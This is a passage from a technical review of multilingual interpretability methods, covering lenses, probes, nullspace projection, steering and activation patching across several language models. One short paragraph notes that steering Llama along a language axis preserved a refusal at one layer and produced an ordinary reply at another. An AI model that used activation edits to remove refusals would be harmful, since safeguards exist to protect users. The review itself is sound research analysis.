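The tuned lens now shows "fleur" in the middle layer, although the third number there is still 0. In effect, the map identifies the input language, as a linear probe would, and uses it to predict the output language. This works on ordinary text because the two languages are the same. On a French-to-English translation prompt, the map would wrongly predict "fleur".

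Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on web text with equal numbers of examples from 27 languages, so at most about 4% of the examples were in English and nearly all the others trained the lenses to predict another language. Their tuned-lens results also come from ordinary text, so they can't show whether the prompt's language appears because the state already favours its words or because the map has inferred it from the input. A test on translation prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

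The tuned lens can still be a good predictor of the model's output. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, an English model, Belrose and colleagues removed directions one at a time and measured the effect on both the tuned lens and the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens relied on much of the same information as the model. But even a lens that predicts the output well can't show at what point the model itself switches to French.

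### Pretraining, subject matter and instruction tuning

OLMo-2 and Apertus are the only models in the study whose developers released checkpoints (copies saved during training). Bayazit and colleagues compared ten checkpoints of each, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, on PUD sentences in 21 languages. They also counted "confident" pivots, in which a language other than the prompt's had a probability of at least 0.6.

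In OLMo-2, dominance under the mixture was high from the first checkpoint onward, while dominance under the lens took the first 20 to 30% of training to settle. Confident pivots were rare under the mixture but moderately common under the lens, where they slowly increased. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to training mostly on English, which they think leaves the languages geometrically separate but the output words biased towards English.

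Both methods showed an abrupt change in Apertus between about 20% and 40% of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. The checkpoints are roughly 420 billion tokens apart, so only two or three fall in this interval, and the change could have been much faster than it appears. In both models, most of the change was in the last quarter of the layers.

Agreement between the mixture and the lens stayed low throughout training, especially in Apertus. Both methods had high dominance in its late layers by then, so the low agreement there can't simply result from near-random choices between languages with similar scores. The two methods must often have identified different languages as clearly dominant.

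The subject of the text mattered much less. Curves for questions about science, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities had largely the same shape as each other and as those for PUD sentences. This is some evidence that the mixture, which was fitted to PUD sentences, also works on exam questions. Adding candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as one would expect.

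Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, also had little effect. Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to make the models favour English more, because its data is often less multilingual than the original training text. They found no systematic shift towards English, and the differences it made were much smaller than those between checkpoints.

### Different quantities or faulty measurement

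Bayazit and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that the methods measure different things, in which case the mixture and the lens can both be right. They can't decide which method best reflects a model's internal language because they have no ground truth for it.

Part of the question can be checked, however, because the prompt's language is known and the mixture learned from states labelled with it. If the mixture assigns a French prompt to Spanish, it has made a classification error, but this counts as a finding about the model in the pivot rate. French and Spanish states may have become alike at that layer, or the mixture may have missed a difference that another classifier would find. A linear probe on the same states would help distinguish these cases, but the study doesn't include one.

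Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, made this comparison in 21 other models, using ten languages. They fitted mixtures with full covariance matrices after applying the same 98% rule. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, the rule kept only two directions out of a thousand or more. They then trained linear probes on three versions of the states:

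| States given to the linear probe | Accuracy in layers where the mixture found strong mixing |
|---|---|
| Full state | at least 96% |
| Only the directions that the rule kept | about 10%, which is chance |
| Only the directions that the rule discarded | 96–99% |

The languages were still easy to tell apart in these layers, but they differed along directions that were not passed to the mixture. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to anisotropy, in which hidden states cluster in a narrow cone and vary mostly along a few directions. Their appendix doesn't make clear whether the linear probes classified whole sentences or single tokens. Sentences would be easier to classify, but that can't explain why accuracy differed so much between the kept and discarded directions.

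The mixture's scores are consistent with this. At the layer with the most mixing, another language scored higher than the correct one for 90% of tokens in Qwen3-8B and 89% in SmolLM3-3B, about the 90% error rate expected from random guesses among ten languages. Shani and Basirat's middle-layer results may have a similar cause. Most languages had an average probability of about 0.10 on text in the other languages, close to the 0.11 that an uninformed mixture would give each of nine languages. Some information remained, since the most probable language was correct for 41 to 93% of tokens, depending on the model and language.

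It is unknown whether this explains the early mixing in Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus. Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98% rule but don't report how many directions it kept, and none of their models are among the 21. The number of directions can also affect dominance. If each direction favours French over English by 0.05 on the log scale, two directions give French a probability of 52.5%, while 100 give it 99.3%. A mixture with diagonal covariances adds up this evidence even when several directions carry the same information, which can make it overconfident. OLMo-2's high dominance and Apertus's low early dominance could therefore partly reflect how many directions remained. Reporting that number for every layer would be an easy way to check this.

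The Apertus results are another reason to doubt the mixture. Even in the model's late layers, the mixture sometimes assigned the highest probability to a single language that was neither English nor the prompt's language. It's hard to see why a model would switch to an unrelated third language just before producing the next word of an ordinary text.

The logit lens can also be biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues compared how often the lens and the final layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B favoured each vocabulary token across a large sample of text. The two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested differed by only 0.0068 bits. If many of the favoured tokens in a multilingual model are English, the lens will overstate the role of English.

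Without a ground truth, researchers can still test which measures predict something useful. Holmström and colleagues trained their 21 models on tasks in English, tested them in other languages, and compared the results with the mixture's scores and a second measure based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours in the full state space come from other languages. The nearest-neighbour measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in those languages, versus 0.52 for the mixture.

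The mixture showed almost no mixing in either XGLM-4.5B or the mainly English OPT-6.7B, but XGLM had a far higher nearest-neighbour score (0.44 against 0.15) and did much better across languages (0.55 against 0.41). This is limited evidence for the nearest-neighbour measure, because the 21 models belong to only five families, but stronger evidence that the mixture can miss sharing as well as exaggerate it.

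The nearest-neighbour measure also helps check changes during training. In BLOOM-1.1B, the mixture's mixing score jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. The nearest-neighbour score jumped over the same interval, so the change wasn't due only to the 98% rule. The two measures agreed less on the effect of instruction tuning in BLOOM-560M. The mixture's score rose from 0.21 to 0.84 as the number of directions fell from 20 to two, while the nearest-neighbour score rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. In the larger BLOOM-7.1B and Qwen3-8B, instruction tuning caused only modest shifts, consistent with Bayazit and colleagues' findings at a similar size.

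The methods probably measure different quantities, and the mixture probably sometimes measures its own badly. Bayazit and colleagues' results can't establish how much each contributes to the disagreement. They tested only one geometric classifier, they don't know whether the disagreement persists in much larger models, and they included no languages with very little training text. They also didn't intervene on the hidden states to test whether a language signal affects the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* combined the logit lens with activation patching on the same prompts, and the two methods mostly agreed on the layers where English and the other scripts appear.

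## Steering and removing the language direction

Researchers test whether a model uses the language information in its hidden states by editing the states and observing the output. Steering can show that a direction controls the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. Ablation tests whether it does by removing the direction. If the output language then changes, the model probably relied on that direction, provided that the edit did no other damage. If nothing changes, either the output doesn't depend on the information or the state contains another copy of it.

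### Iterative nullspace projection

To remove a probe's direction w from a state h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

Now w·h′ is zero for every state, so this probe gives every sentence the same score. A new probe may still succeed along a different direction. *Null It Out*, the 2020 paper that introduced iterative nullspace projection, deals with this by repeating the removal:

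1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of all the states.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

The method is named after the nullspace of a probe, the set of vectors that the probe's weights map to zero. The product of the projections, P = P_m … P_1 P_0, is a single matrix that performs all the removals at once.

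For example, suppose English states lie around (0, 0) and French states around (4, 2). The second number is noisy, and the first probe uses only the first number, so w = (1, 0). Projecting out w leaves the means at (0, 0) and (0, 2), so a second probe with w = (0, 1) can still tell the languages apart, though less accurately. The means become equal only after the second projection.

A single projection along the difference between the means, (4, 2), would have achieved this. The method is called mean projection, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested it on gender in word embeddings. One projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it disturbed the similarities between other words less. A related method, LEACE, also removes all linearly decodable information about a property in one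 step but uses the covariance of the states to change them as little as possible.

### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property. Researchers remove the property from the states at one layer, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its performance drops on its normal task, such as predicting missing words. Removing any directions can lower performance, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% after 20 rounds of nullspace projection. If removing 20 random directions lowers it to 44%, the drop to 45% is no evidence that the model used the property.

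Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and used it for the part-of-speech experiments that Belinkov describes.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) casts doubt on iterative nullspace projection as the removal step. Random projections hurt the main task more than nullspace projection did in two of three cases, but never more than mean projection or LEACE did. The paper also gave the models explicit information about the removed property, which should restore most of the lost performance if the removal was selective. In all three cases, this restored performance better after mean projection and LEACE than after nullspace projection, which had apparently removed more than the property.

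### Pushing masked words towards another language

In *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020), Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues used nullspace projection to identify a subspace of Multilingual BERT's states that encodes language identity. When they removed the information that separates English from other languages, the model became less likely to fill gaps in English sentences with English words.

In *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023) pushed hidden states in the last layers of Multilingual BERT and XLM-R towards a chosen language. They paired English with Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Korean, and trained a series of token-level probes for each pair by nullspace projection. They then changed only each state's components along the probes' directions, making every component point towards the chosen language and tripling its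 size. For example, a component of 0.5 towards English would become 1.5 towards Spanish.

They stopped after four rounds of projection, when a probe could still recover some language information. In XLM-R, it took about 32 rounds to reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, and by then the model's predictions were gibberish. XLM-R may be unable to work without language information, or the damage could come from losing 32 directions that also encode other things. Removing 32 random directions instead would help distinguish these explanations.

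To measure the effect of a push, Srinivasan and colleagues masked a word in each test sentence. In "I ate a cherry", they masked "cherry" and compared the probabilities of "cherry", its Spanish translation "cereza", random English and Spanish words such as "lápiz" (pencil), and a word from a third language. When they pushed Multilingual BERT away from the sentence's language, correct translations became more probable in 98% of cases, but random words in the new language also became more probable. In XLM-R, each became more probable in 92% of cases. The probabilities of words from third languages changed little. The models therefore use the language direction, but the push did not specifically favour the right translation.

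This doesn't mean that the languages share no meaning. Ignoring the small extra layer that these models apply before scoring words, a change v in the state changes the log-odds of "cereza" against "lápiz" by

(u(cereza) − u(lápiz)) · v

where u is a word's row in the unembedding matrix. If v raises all Spanish words equally, this is zero. "Cereza" then gets no special boost, yet it remains the more probable of the two if it was already ahead. A better test would be whether the correct translation ranks first among all Spanish words after the push. One printed example isn't encouraging. After a push towards Spanish, the top predictions for the place a wandering cat came to included "la", "del" and "más", which are common Spanish words but don't fit the sentence.

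A second experiment used factual statements and 16 rounds of projection, and also covered the Hindi–Korean pair. In XLM-R, the correct answer in the new language became more probable in 95% of cases, compared with 86% for random words. This is weak evidence that the projection favors words with the right meaning, although Multilingual BERT again showed no sign of this.

### A language axis in Qwen and Llama

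Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, asked the same question about two small generative models, Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). The main experiments used 500 English–Chinese sentence pairs from FLORES-200, and a replication used 100 English–Spanish pairs.

Srivastav found one direction, or "language axis", for each layer and language pair:

1. Collect the states of 20,000 sentence pairs from United Nations documents and subtract their overall mean μ.
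2. Use principal component analysis to find the 150 directions along which these states vary most.
3. For each direction, divide the difference between the two languages' means by the spread within the languages. This ratio is Cohen's d.
4. Choose the direction with the largest ratio and give it length 1. Call it d.

Steering replaces the hidden state h with h + αΔd, where d is the language direction and Δ is the average distance between the languages along it. Setting α = 1 moves an average English state to the average Chinese position along d. The controls added random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

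The outcome was the share of Chinese characters in the model's output. The table gives results for Qwen at layer 18 with α = 5.

| Prompt | No steering | Language axis | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, steered towards Chinese | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese, steered towards English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

The choice of direction matters, since steering by the same amount along a random direction has almost no effect. In Llama's late layers, however, random vectors also changed the language in some cases. As with negation, random vectors are a weak control anyway. Steering along another high-variance direction, such as the runner-up in step 4 or one that separates topics, would be a stricter test.

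The layers at which steering worked depended on the languages and the model. In Qwen, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and met strong resistance at layer 12, but steering from Chinese to English did not meet this resistance. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. Llama showed no comparable resistance, and steering worked in both its early and late layers. Srivastav suggests that Qwen's layer 12 marks a transition from language-neutral meaning to language-specific form. That explanation should also apply to Spanish and to other models, but the reported patterns differ too much to support a general boundary.

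Srivastav describes the steered outputs as fluent translations that preserve meaning, but in the printed examples the model replies to the test sentences instead of translating them, and steering can change the content of its replies. One Chinese prompt was about Bob Dylan's 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Without steering, Qwen replied that he had received the prize. When steered towards English at layer 18, it replied that he never had.

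A similar problem affects the claim that safety behaviour is independent of the language axis. Llama refused a Spanish prompt, and steering at layer 5 produced a refusal in English. The prompt is a harmless quotation about mice that no longer have diabetes, though Srivastav calls it harmful. In the same set of examples, steering at layer 9 produced an ordinary reply instead of a refusal. One preserved refusal is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that safety training in English carries over to other languages, especially when steering at another layer gave the opposite result.

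### Ablating the axis

To test whether the models need the axis, Srivastav set each state's position on it to the overall mean:

h′ = h − [(h − μ)·d] d

Ablating the language direction in Qwen's early and middle layers didn't change the share of Chinese characters in its responses to Chinese prompts, which stayed at 0.890. Ablating it at the last layer, 24, lowered the share to 0.176. In Llama, ablation at the last layer lowered the share from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav concludes that the models determine the output language in their late layers and default to English when the language signal is removed.

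The results for early and middle layers don't show that the language signal there is unused. Suppose two languages are offset by 3 along one component and 4 along another, with standard deviations within each language of 1 and 2. Cohen's d is 3 for the first component and 2 for the second, so the method ablates the first, which leaves the larger part of the offset in place. If the components are independent and normally distributed within each language, a linear probe's accuracy falls only from about 96% to 84%, and later layers could still use the second component to identify the language. Srivastav acknowledges that the encoding seems partly redundant, since ablating a single axis often failed to remove the language, particularly in Spanish.

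The last layer is a special case because no later layer can restore what ablation removes. Only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix follow, so ablating the language direction there tests how it affects token scores. A large effect shows that the scores depend on the direction, but not that the output language was selected at that layer.

Strong steering at the last layer also produced repetitive loops in both models. Srivastav gives repetition rates for steering but not for ablation, so it's unclear how much of the text with few Chinese characters was normal English rather than symbols or repeated fragments of Latin text, which would also lower the Chinese share. Milder edits at layer 24 could work, however. Steering English prompts towards Chinese with α = 0.5 gave a Chinese share of 0.981 and a repetition rate of only 0.036.

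That result is hard to reconcile with an English default. The calibration data has equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so μ lies halfway between the two languages on the axis. Ablation should therefore leave a Chinese prompt's states at the halfway point, and steering with α = 0.5 should move an average English state there too. If English were what remains without a language signal, the steered English prompts should have produced English text. Instead, they produced almost entirely Chinese text, while the ablated Chinese prompts produced mostly non-Chinese text.

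One possible reason is that states during a chat reply have a different average from states for United Nations documents, so the midpoint calibrated on the documents is wrong for chat. Ablating a Chinese–Spanish axis would test for an English default more clearly, because English is at neither end of that axis.

### Three claims about removal

Most of these difficulties come from treating one successful edit as proof that the language is gone. The clearest test of that assumption is by Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They re-examined an idea from *When Less Language is More* (2025), which reports that removing language-specific information, most effectively in the middle layers, improves reasoning across languages. They separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

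1. The edit defeats a fixed probe, one trained before the edit.
2. The edit exhausts the linearly decodable information, so that even a new probe fails.
3. The edit changes what the model generates.

They tested the first two claims on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-7B and GLM-Z1-9B. They found language directions using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, in English and machine-translated into ten other languages. The probes used MGSM, a set of 250 school-level problems in the same eleven languages. All states came from the final prompt token.

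Punglia and colleagues built the language subspace in two ways. The mean-based method finds the directions along which the eleven language means differ, and there can be at most ten of these. The translation-based method subtracts from each state the average over all versions of the same problem, scales the remainders to equal length, and finds the directions along which they vary most, which can number more than ten. For comparison, they used random directions and the main directions of variation in the states regardless of language.

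Before removing anything, they measured how much of the difference between two versions of a problem lay inside each subspace. The share was lowest between 51% and 67% of the way through the models. At those layers, ten mean-based directions captured 24.0 to 44.8% of the squared difference on MGSM, and ten translation-based directions 29.6 to 46.2%. In R1-Distill and GLM, the unlabelled main directions captured more than the mean-based ones. So more than half of what changed in translation lay outside the supposed language subspace, and part of what lay inside wasn't specific to language.

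For the probe tests, Punglia and colleagues removed each subspace completely at a single layer. They trained the frozen probe on the original states and tested it on the edited ones. They trained the retrained probe on edited states and tested it on edited states from other problems. All versions of a problem stayed on the same side of the train-test split. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy after ten directions were removed. Its accuracy before removal was 100%, and chance is about 9%. The last column gives the retrained probe's lowest accuracy in any setting they tried.

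| Model and layer | Mean-based | Translation-based | Unlabelled | Random | Retrained, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18 | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-8B, 21 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 99.71% |
| R1-Distill-7B, 16 | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.85% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, 20 | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 99.93% |

Even after Punglia and colleagues removed 100 translation-based directions, a newly trained probe identified the language almost perfectly. The frozen probe made many errors after removal in three of the models, but those errors overstate how much language information was lost.

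Removing the unlabelled directions reduced the frozen probe's accuracy about as much as removing the language directions, whereas removing random directions did not reduce it, which shows how weak a random control can be. Some of the reduction may also come from the projection method rather than from lost information. The projection sets each removed coordinate to zero instead of its average, which can shift the states of all languages by a common vector and make the frozen probe's thresholds wrong even for differences that remain intact. In R1-Distill, the frozen probe was more accurate after the removal of 100 translation-based directions (99.5%) than after the removal of ten (92.5%), so its accuracy clearly does not measure how much information is left.

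The retrained probes, which learned from MGSM, must have succeeded by using differences between the languages' MGSM states that the directions fitted on MATH did not cover. Ten directions are enough to make eleven means identical, so removing the full mean-based subspace gives all languages the same mean on the MATH problems. A fully trained linear probe on those MATH states would therefore be at chance, as it would be after exact centring.

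The experiment therefore shows that removing a subspace fitted on one dataset doesn't remove language information from another, even when both consist of maths problems. It doesn't show that linear removal is impossible. Fitting the subspace on the MGSM training problems and testing on the held-out ones would show how much language information remains when the removal is designed for MGSM. For editing a deployed model, though, the result across datasets is the relevant one, because users' prompts won't match the calibration data.

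### Better answers in the wrong language

The third claim is about generation, which Punglia and colleagues tested only in Qwen2.5-7B. They tried 37 versions of the edit, varying the subspace, the number of directions, the strength and the type of removal. The standard version reduced the language component by 30% at layers 10 to 19 and increased it by 30% at layers 20 to 27. The idea is that language differences interfere with reasoning in the middle layers but are needed in the upper layers to produce the right language.

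They measured accuracy, fidelity (the share of answers in the language of the problem) and joint accuracy (the share of answers both correct and in that language). The table compares no edit with the two edits that did best on accuracy and on joint accuracy. A full dose is the standard strength.

| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
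| Ten mean-based directions, half dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One mean-based direction, full dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The most accurate edit raised accuracy by almost three points, but nearly a fifth of the model's answers were no longer identifiably in the language of the problem. Someone who asks a question in Swahili may not be able to use a correct answer in English. On the joint measure of accuracy and answer language, the edit made the model 8.8 points worse.

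The edit along one direction raised joint accuracy by 1.60 points, or about 44 of 2,750 answers. Only three of the 37 versions beat the unedited model on this measure. Punglia and colleagues chose the best version on the same problems they used to evaluate it, and they note that the result needs confirmation on new problems.

The limit on answer length could also explain some of the gains. Without any edit, 78.8% of the Telugu answers and 36.8% of the Bengali ones reached the 512-token limit. English usually needs fewer tokens for the same content, so an edit that pushed the model into English could raise accuracy simply because more solutions reached their final answer before the cut-off.

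Punglia and colleagues tested whether a change of language alone can raise accuracy by changing the prompt rather than editing the model. They kept the problem in its original language but wrote the eight worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. In Qwen2.5, English examples raised accuracy by 1.78 points and lowered fidelity by 64.71 points, while Chinese examples raised accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered fidelity by 95.45 points. Joint accuracy fell in every model with either language.

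An accuracy gain of this size therefore doesn't require any change to the hidden states. It is less certain that the edits work in the same way as the prompts. The edit that most improved accuracy gained 2.95 points and lost only about 19 points of fidelity, a much milder trade-off than either prompt produced. The prompt experiments also differed in covering nine languages instead of eleven and allowing longer answers.

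The trade-off can be avoided. In GLM, English examples lowered joint accuracy from 70.44% to 14.71%, but adding an instruction to answer in the problem's language raised it to 72.49%. With a different random seed, the score with the instruction was 72.04%, slightly below the 73.78% for an ordinary prompt. The instruction clearly restored the right language, but it gave no consistent gain over the ordinary prompt.

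These results do not refute the earlier study, which tuned strengths separately for each language and reported gains for Qwen2.5 in both accuracy (0.94 points) and fidelity (4.69 points). Punglia and colleagues used fixed rules for all languages, and they say explicitly that their losses don't change how those gains should be interpreted.

The generation tests also don't extend the probe tests, because they rescale a component instead of removing it. They scale it down by 30%, which is reversible and so removes no information, and scale it up in later layers. None of the 37 versions uses random or unlabelled directions, the kind of control that amnesic probing requires. The results show that editing a language subspace can change the language of the answers, but not how much of the effect is specific to that subspace or whether the language information that survives projection affects generation.

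### How late layers could read an early signal

If language remains decodable throughout a model, later layers could be using a signal present from the start. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small 12-layer GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90% of the text, and also studied Llama-3.2-1B.

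After attention, each layer of a transformer applies a feed-forward network to each position separately. A cross-layer transcoder replaces these networks with features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the state at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Researchers can estimate the direct effect of one feature on another by multiplying what the earlier feature writes, how the model carries it forward, and what the later feature reads. They hold attention and normalisation fixed to make the effects linear.

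Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of late-layer features that were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. In their attribution graphs, these features received input from early-layer features and from the token embeddings. On this account, a probe near the input finds a language signal that late layers use to select words in the right language. Most features in the middle layers were active across languages, so a language signal can pass through layers whose features are largely shared.

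To test the late features, the researchers switched off those for one language and added those for another, using activations from translated prompts. Words in the new language rose substantially in the ranking, although getting exactly the right word usually required further changes. This supports a causal role for the late features. However, the only evidence linking them to the early layers comes from the attribution graphs. Removing the early language features and checking whether the late ones still activate would test this link directly.

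The transcoder also only approximates the model. Harrasse and colleagues stopped training it once it explained more than 70% of the variance in what it replaced, and most of the attribution work was on models with fewer than 200 million parameters. They found fewer of these high-frequency features for English, the dominant language, and take this as a sign that English is a default that needs less explicit marking. That fits Srivastav's interpretation better than it fits the steering result at layer 24.

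One set of their figures conflicts with their own definition. They call a feature specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Two languages could then share a specific feature only if each accounted for exactly half of those sequences, so overlap should be close to zero. But they report that 77 to 89% of such features overlap between languages, and that the overlap with English grows with the share of training text that is in English. These figures must rest on some other definition, so they can't show how separate the languages are.

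### How separable languages are

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines whether removing one language's direction also affects other languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It covers four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 pairs.

For each pair, they took words that are single tokens in both languages and averaged the differences between their rows in the unembedding matrix. They then compared the resulting directions with an adjusted inner product,

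⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance of the rows over the whole vocabulary. The adjustment keeps directions in which all tokens vary a lot from dominating the comparison. If two directions have an inner product near zero, Marinov and colleagues treat them as approximately separable, meaning that a change along one should not affect the other.

Directions for pairs with no language in common, such as French–Spanish and German–Swedish, were mostly close to perpendicular. Directions for pairs that share a language can't be expected to be perpendicular. For example, if English, French and German were perpendicular vectors of equal length, the directions from English to French and from English to German would have a cosine of 0.5 because both start at English. Since unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, Marinov and colleagues rely more on the exceptions, which tended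 to involve related languages. For instance, French and Spanish Wikipedia texts also differed noticeably along the direction from Italian to Portuguese.

Some of the overlap comes from spelling conventions. Directions involving German were associated with a direction for capital letters, because German capitalises all nouns. Removing a German direction could therefore also affect capitalisation, and a test that only identifies the output language would be unlikely to detect this.

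Marinov and colleagues also tried steering by adding a language direction. This shifted the log-odds between translated words towards the intended language, but gave little control over generated text. The shift is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. They built the direction from differences between rows of the unembedding matrix, and in the framework they adopt, the edited state goes straight to that same matrix, so an average shift towards the intended language follows largely from how the direction was built.

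Because related languages overlap, a direction that steers a model from English towards Spanish may represent Spanish in particular or something that Romance languages share. The steering studies have not tested which. Srinivasan and colleagues checked words from a third language, but no two of their five languages are as close as Spanish and Portuguese. Srivastav steered only between English and one other language at a time. Measuring the probability of Portuguese words while steering from English towards Spanish would show which explanation is right.

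## Patching translation prompts: when language and content take effect

Steering and ablation work only if researchers have found the right direction. Activation patching avoids that search by copying a whole hidden state from one prompt into another. The copied state contains everything the model represents at that position, so the two prompts must differ in a way that shows which part of the state changed the output. Translation prompts suit this method because researchers can vary the output language and the content separately.

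### Copying a state between two prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched Llama-2-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They used the prompt format of Wendler and colleagues, with five translated words followed by a sixth for the model to translate. In one example, the first prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German "Buch" (book), and the second asks for the Chinese translation of the French "citron" (lemon). Both end with an opening quotation mark. The patch has three steps:

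1. Run the model on the German–Italian prompt and save the state of the final quotation mark at one layer.
2. Run the model on the French–Chinese prompt, but replace the state of its final quotation mark at that layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, then compare the probabilities of "lemon" and "book" in Italian and Chinese.

They repeated this for every layer and 200 prompt pairs, counting synonyms from the multilingual dictionary BabelNet as correct.

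| Patched layer | Favoured answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | the language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | the language and the concept |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied state determines the output language but not the concept. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the output language reaches the final position before the concept does. This stage, in which the model outputs "limone", was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where language and concept may reach that position at closer layers.

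The unchanged output at layers 0 to 11 is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The relevant information may be elsewhere, which is how *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output. Or the two states may be interchangeable because they contain the same information. Dumas and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Before layer 12, a state from a prompt with random words and languages did no harm if the prompt had the same layout, while a state from a prompt without any examples did harm from layer 4 onwards. The early state therefore seems to mark where the translation belongs, which is the same in both translation prompts.

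Later layers can overwrite a patch. If the model copies the output language to the final position at layer 12, it may replace anything a researcher inserted at layer 5. Patching therefore starts to work at the layer where the information is in place and no longer overwritten, which can be well after the layer where the model first computed it.

### Averaging a concept over several languages

To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, replacing the states of the last token of "citron" with those of "Buch" from a chosen layer onward. If they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model produced "书", the Chinese word for "book". Starting later had little effect, presumably because information about the concept of a lemon had already reached the final position.

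The model could have done this by turning a shared concept into Chinese or by translating specifically from German into Chinese. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers averaged the states from five prompts about the same concept, each with a different input and output language. If each state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_L, the average is

z_C + (1/5) Σ z_L

and the concept survives intact. This is the offset model from the Multilingual BERT studies, applied to single words. If the concept and language parts were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that the model should struggle to translate.

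The averaged state worked and even raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over five German–Italian prompts with different example words did not raise it, so the gain came from using several languages. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B.

The main test averaged states from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, so one of the five states came from the Chinese word that the model had to produce. This weakens the test because the model could have partly copied that word, and the German–Italian control can't rule that out. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where they had Llama-2 write French definitions of averaged concepts with no French in the source prompts. These definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those from ordinary prompts, or slightly closer.

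*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter translation test that leaves English and both languages of the patched prompt out of the average. The test covered 256 pairs of nouns at 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the right word at least as often as it did in ordinary translation, even early in training.

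They also checked outputs by hand and found that some of the improvement didn't reflect better translation ability. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model normally chose "avocado", but the patch changed its answer to "attorney", which the dataset expected. The model also normally copied the French "tour" into English, but correctly produced "tower" with the patch. Few languages use one word for both lawyers and avocados, so an average over languages favours the meaning they share. A higher score after averaging is compatible with a shared concept, but it doesn't mean the model has a better representation of the word than the one it normally uses.

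### Good and bad translations of the same sentence

Translating single nouns is an unusually simple test. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer patched prompts for whole sentences in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They paired translation directions that the model handles well with ones it handles badly, using the same sentence in both. For example, they selected 550 sentences that the model translated well from Hindi into English (an automatic quality score of at least 0.90) but badly from Kashmiri into English (a score below 0.50).

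Each prompt ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer copied the colon's state from the good direction into the bad one, one layer at a time and only while the model generated its first token. In seven of the 22 pairs of directions they used, both directions have the same target language, so a patch can improve the content but can't switch the language. The target languages differ in the other 15 pairs.

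When a patch improves the output, the copied state may have supplied the sentence's content or only a general instruction, such as to write in English. The researchers used four kinds of patch, or donors, to distinguish between the two.

| Donor | New state | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | good-direction state for the same sentence | right language and right content |
| Shuffled | good-direction state for another sentence | right language, wrong content |
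| Mean | average good-direction state, rescaled to normal length | right language, no specific content |
| Mean difference | original state plus the average difference between good and bad directions | right language, original content kept |

The content of the copied state matters if the matched donor works better than the shuffled one, but not if all four donors work equally well. Using the mean-difference donor is a form of steering, much like Srivastav's single-direction edits.

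### English first, then content

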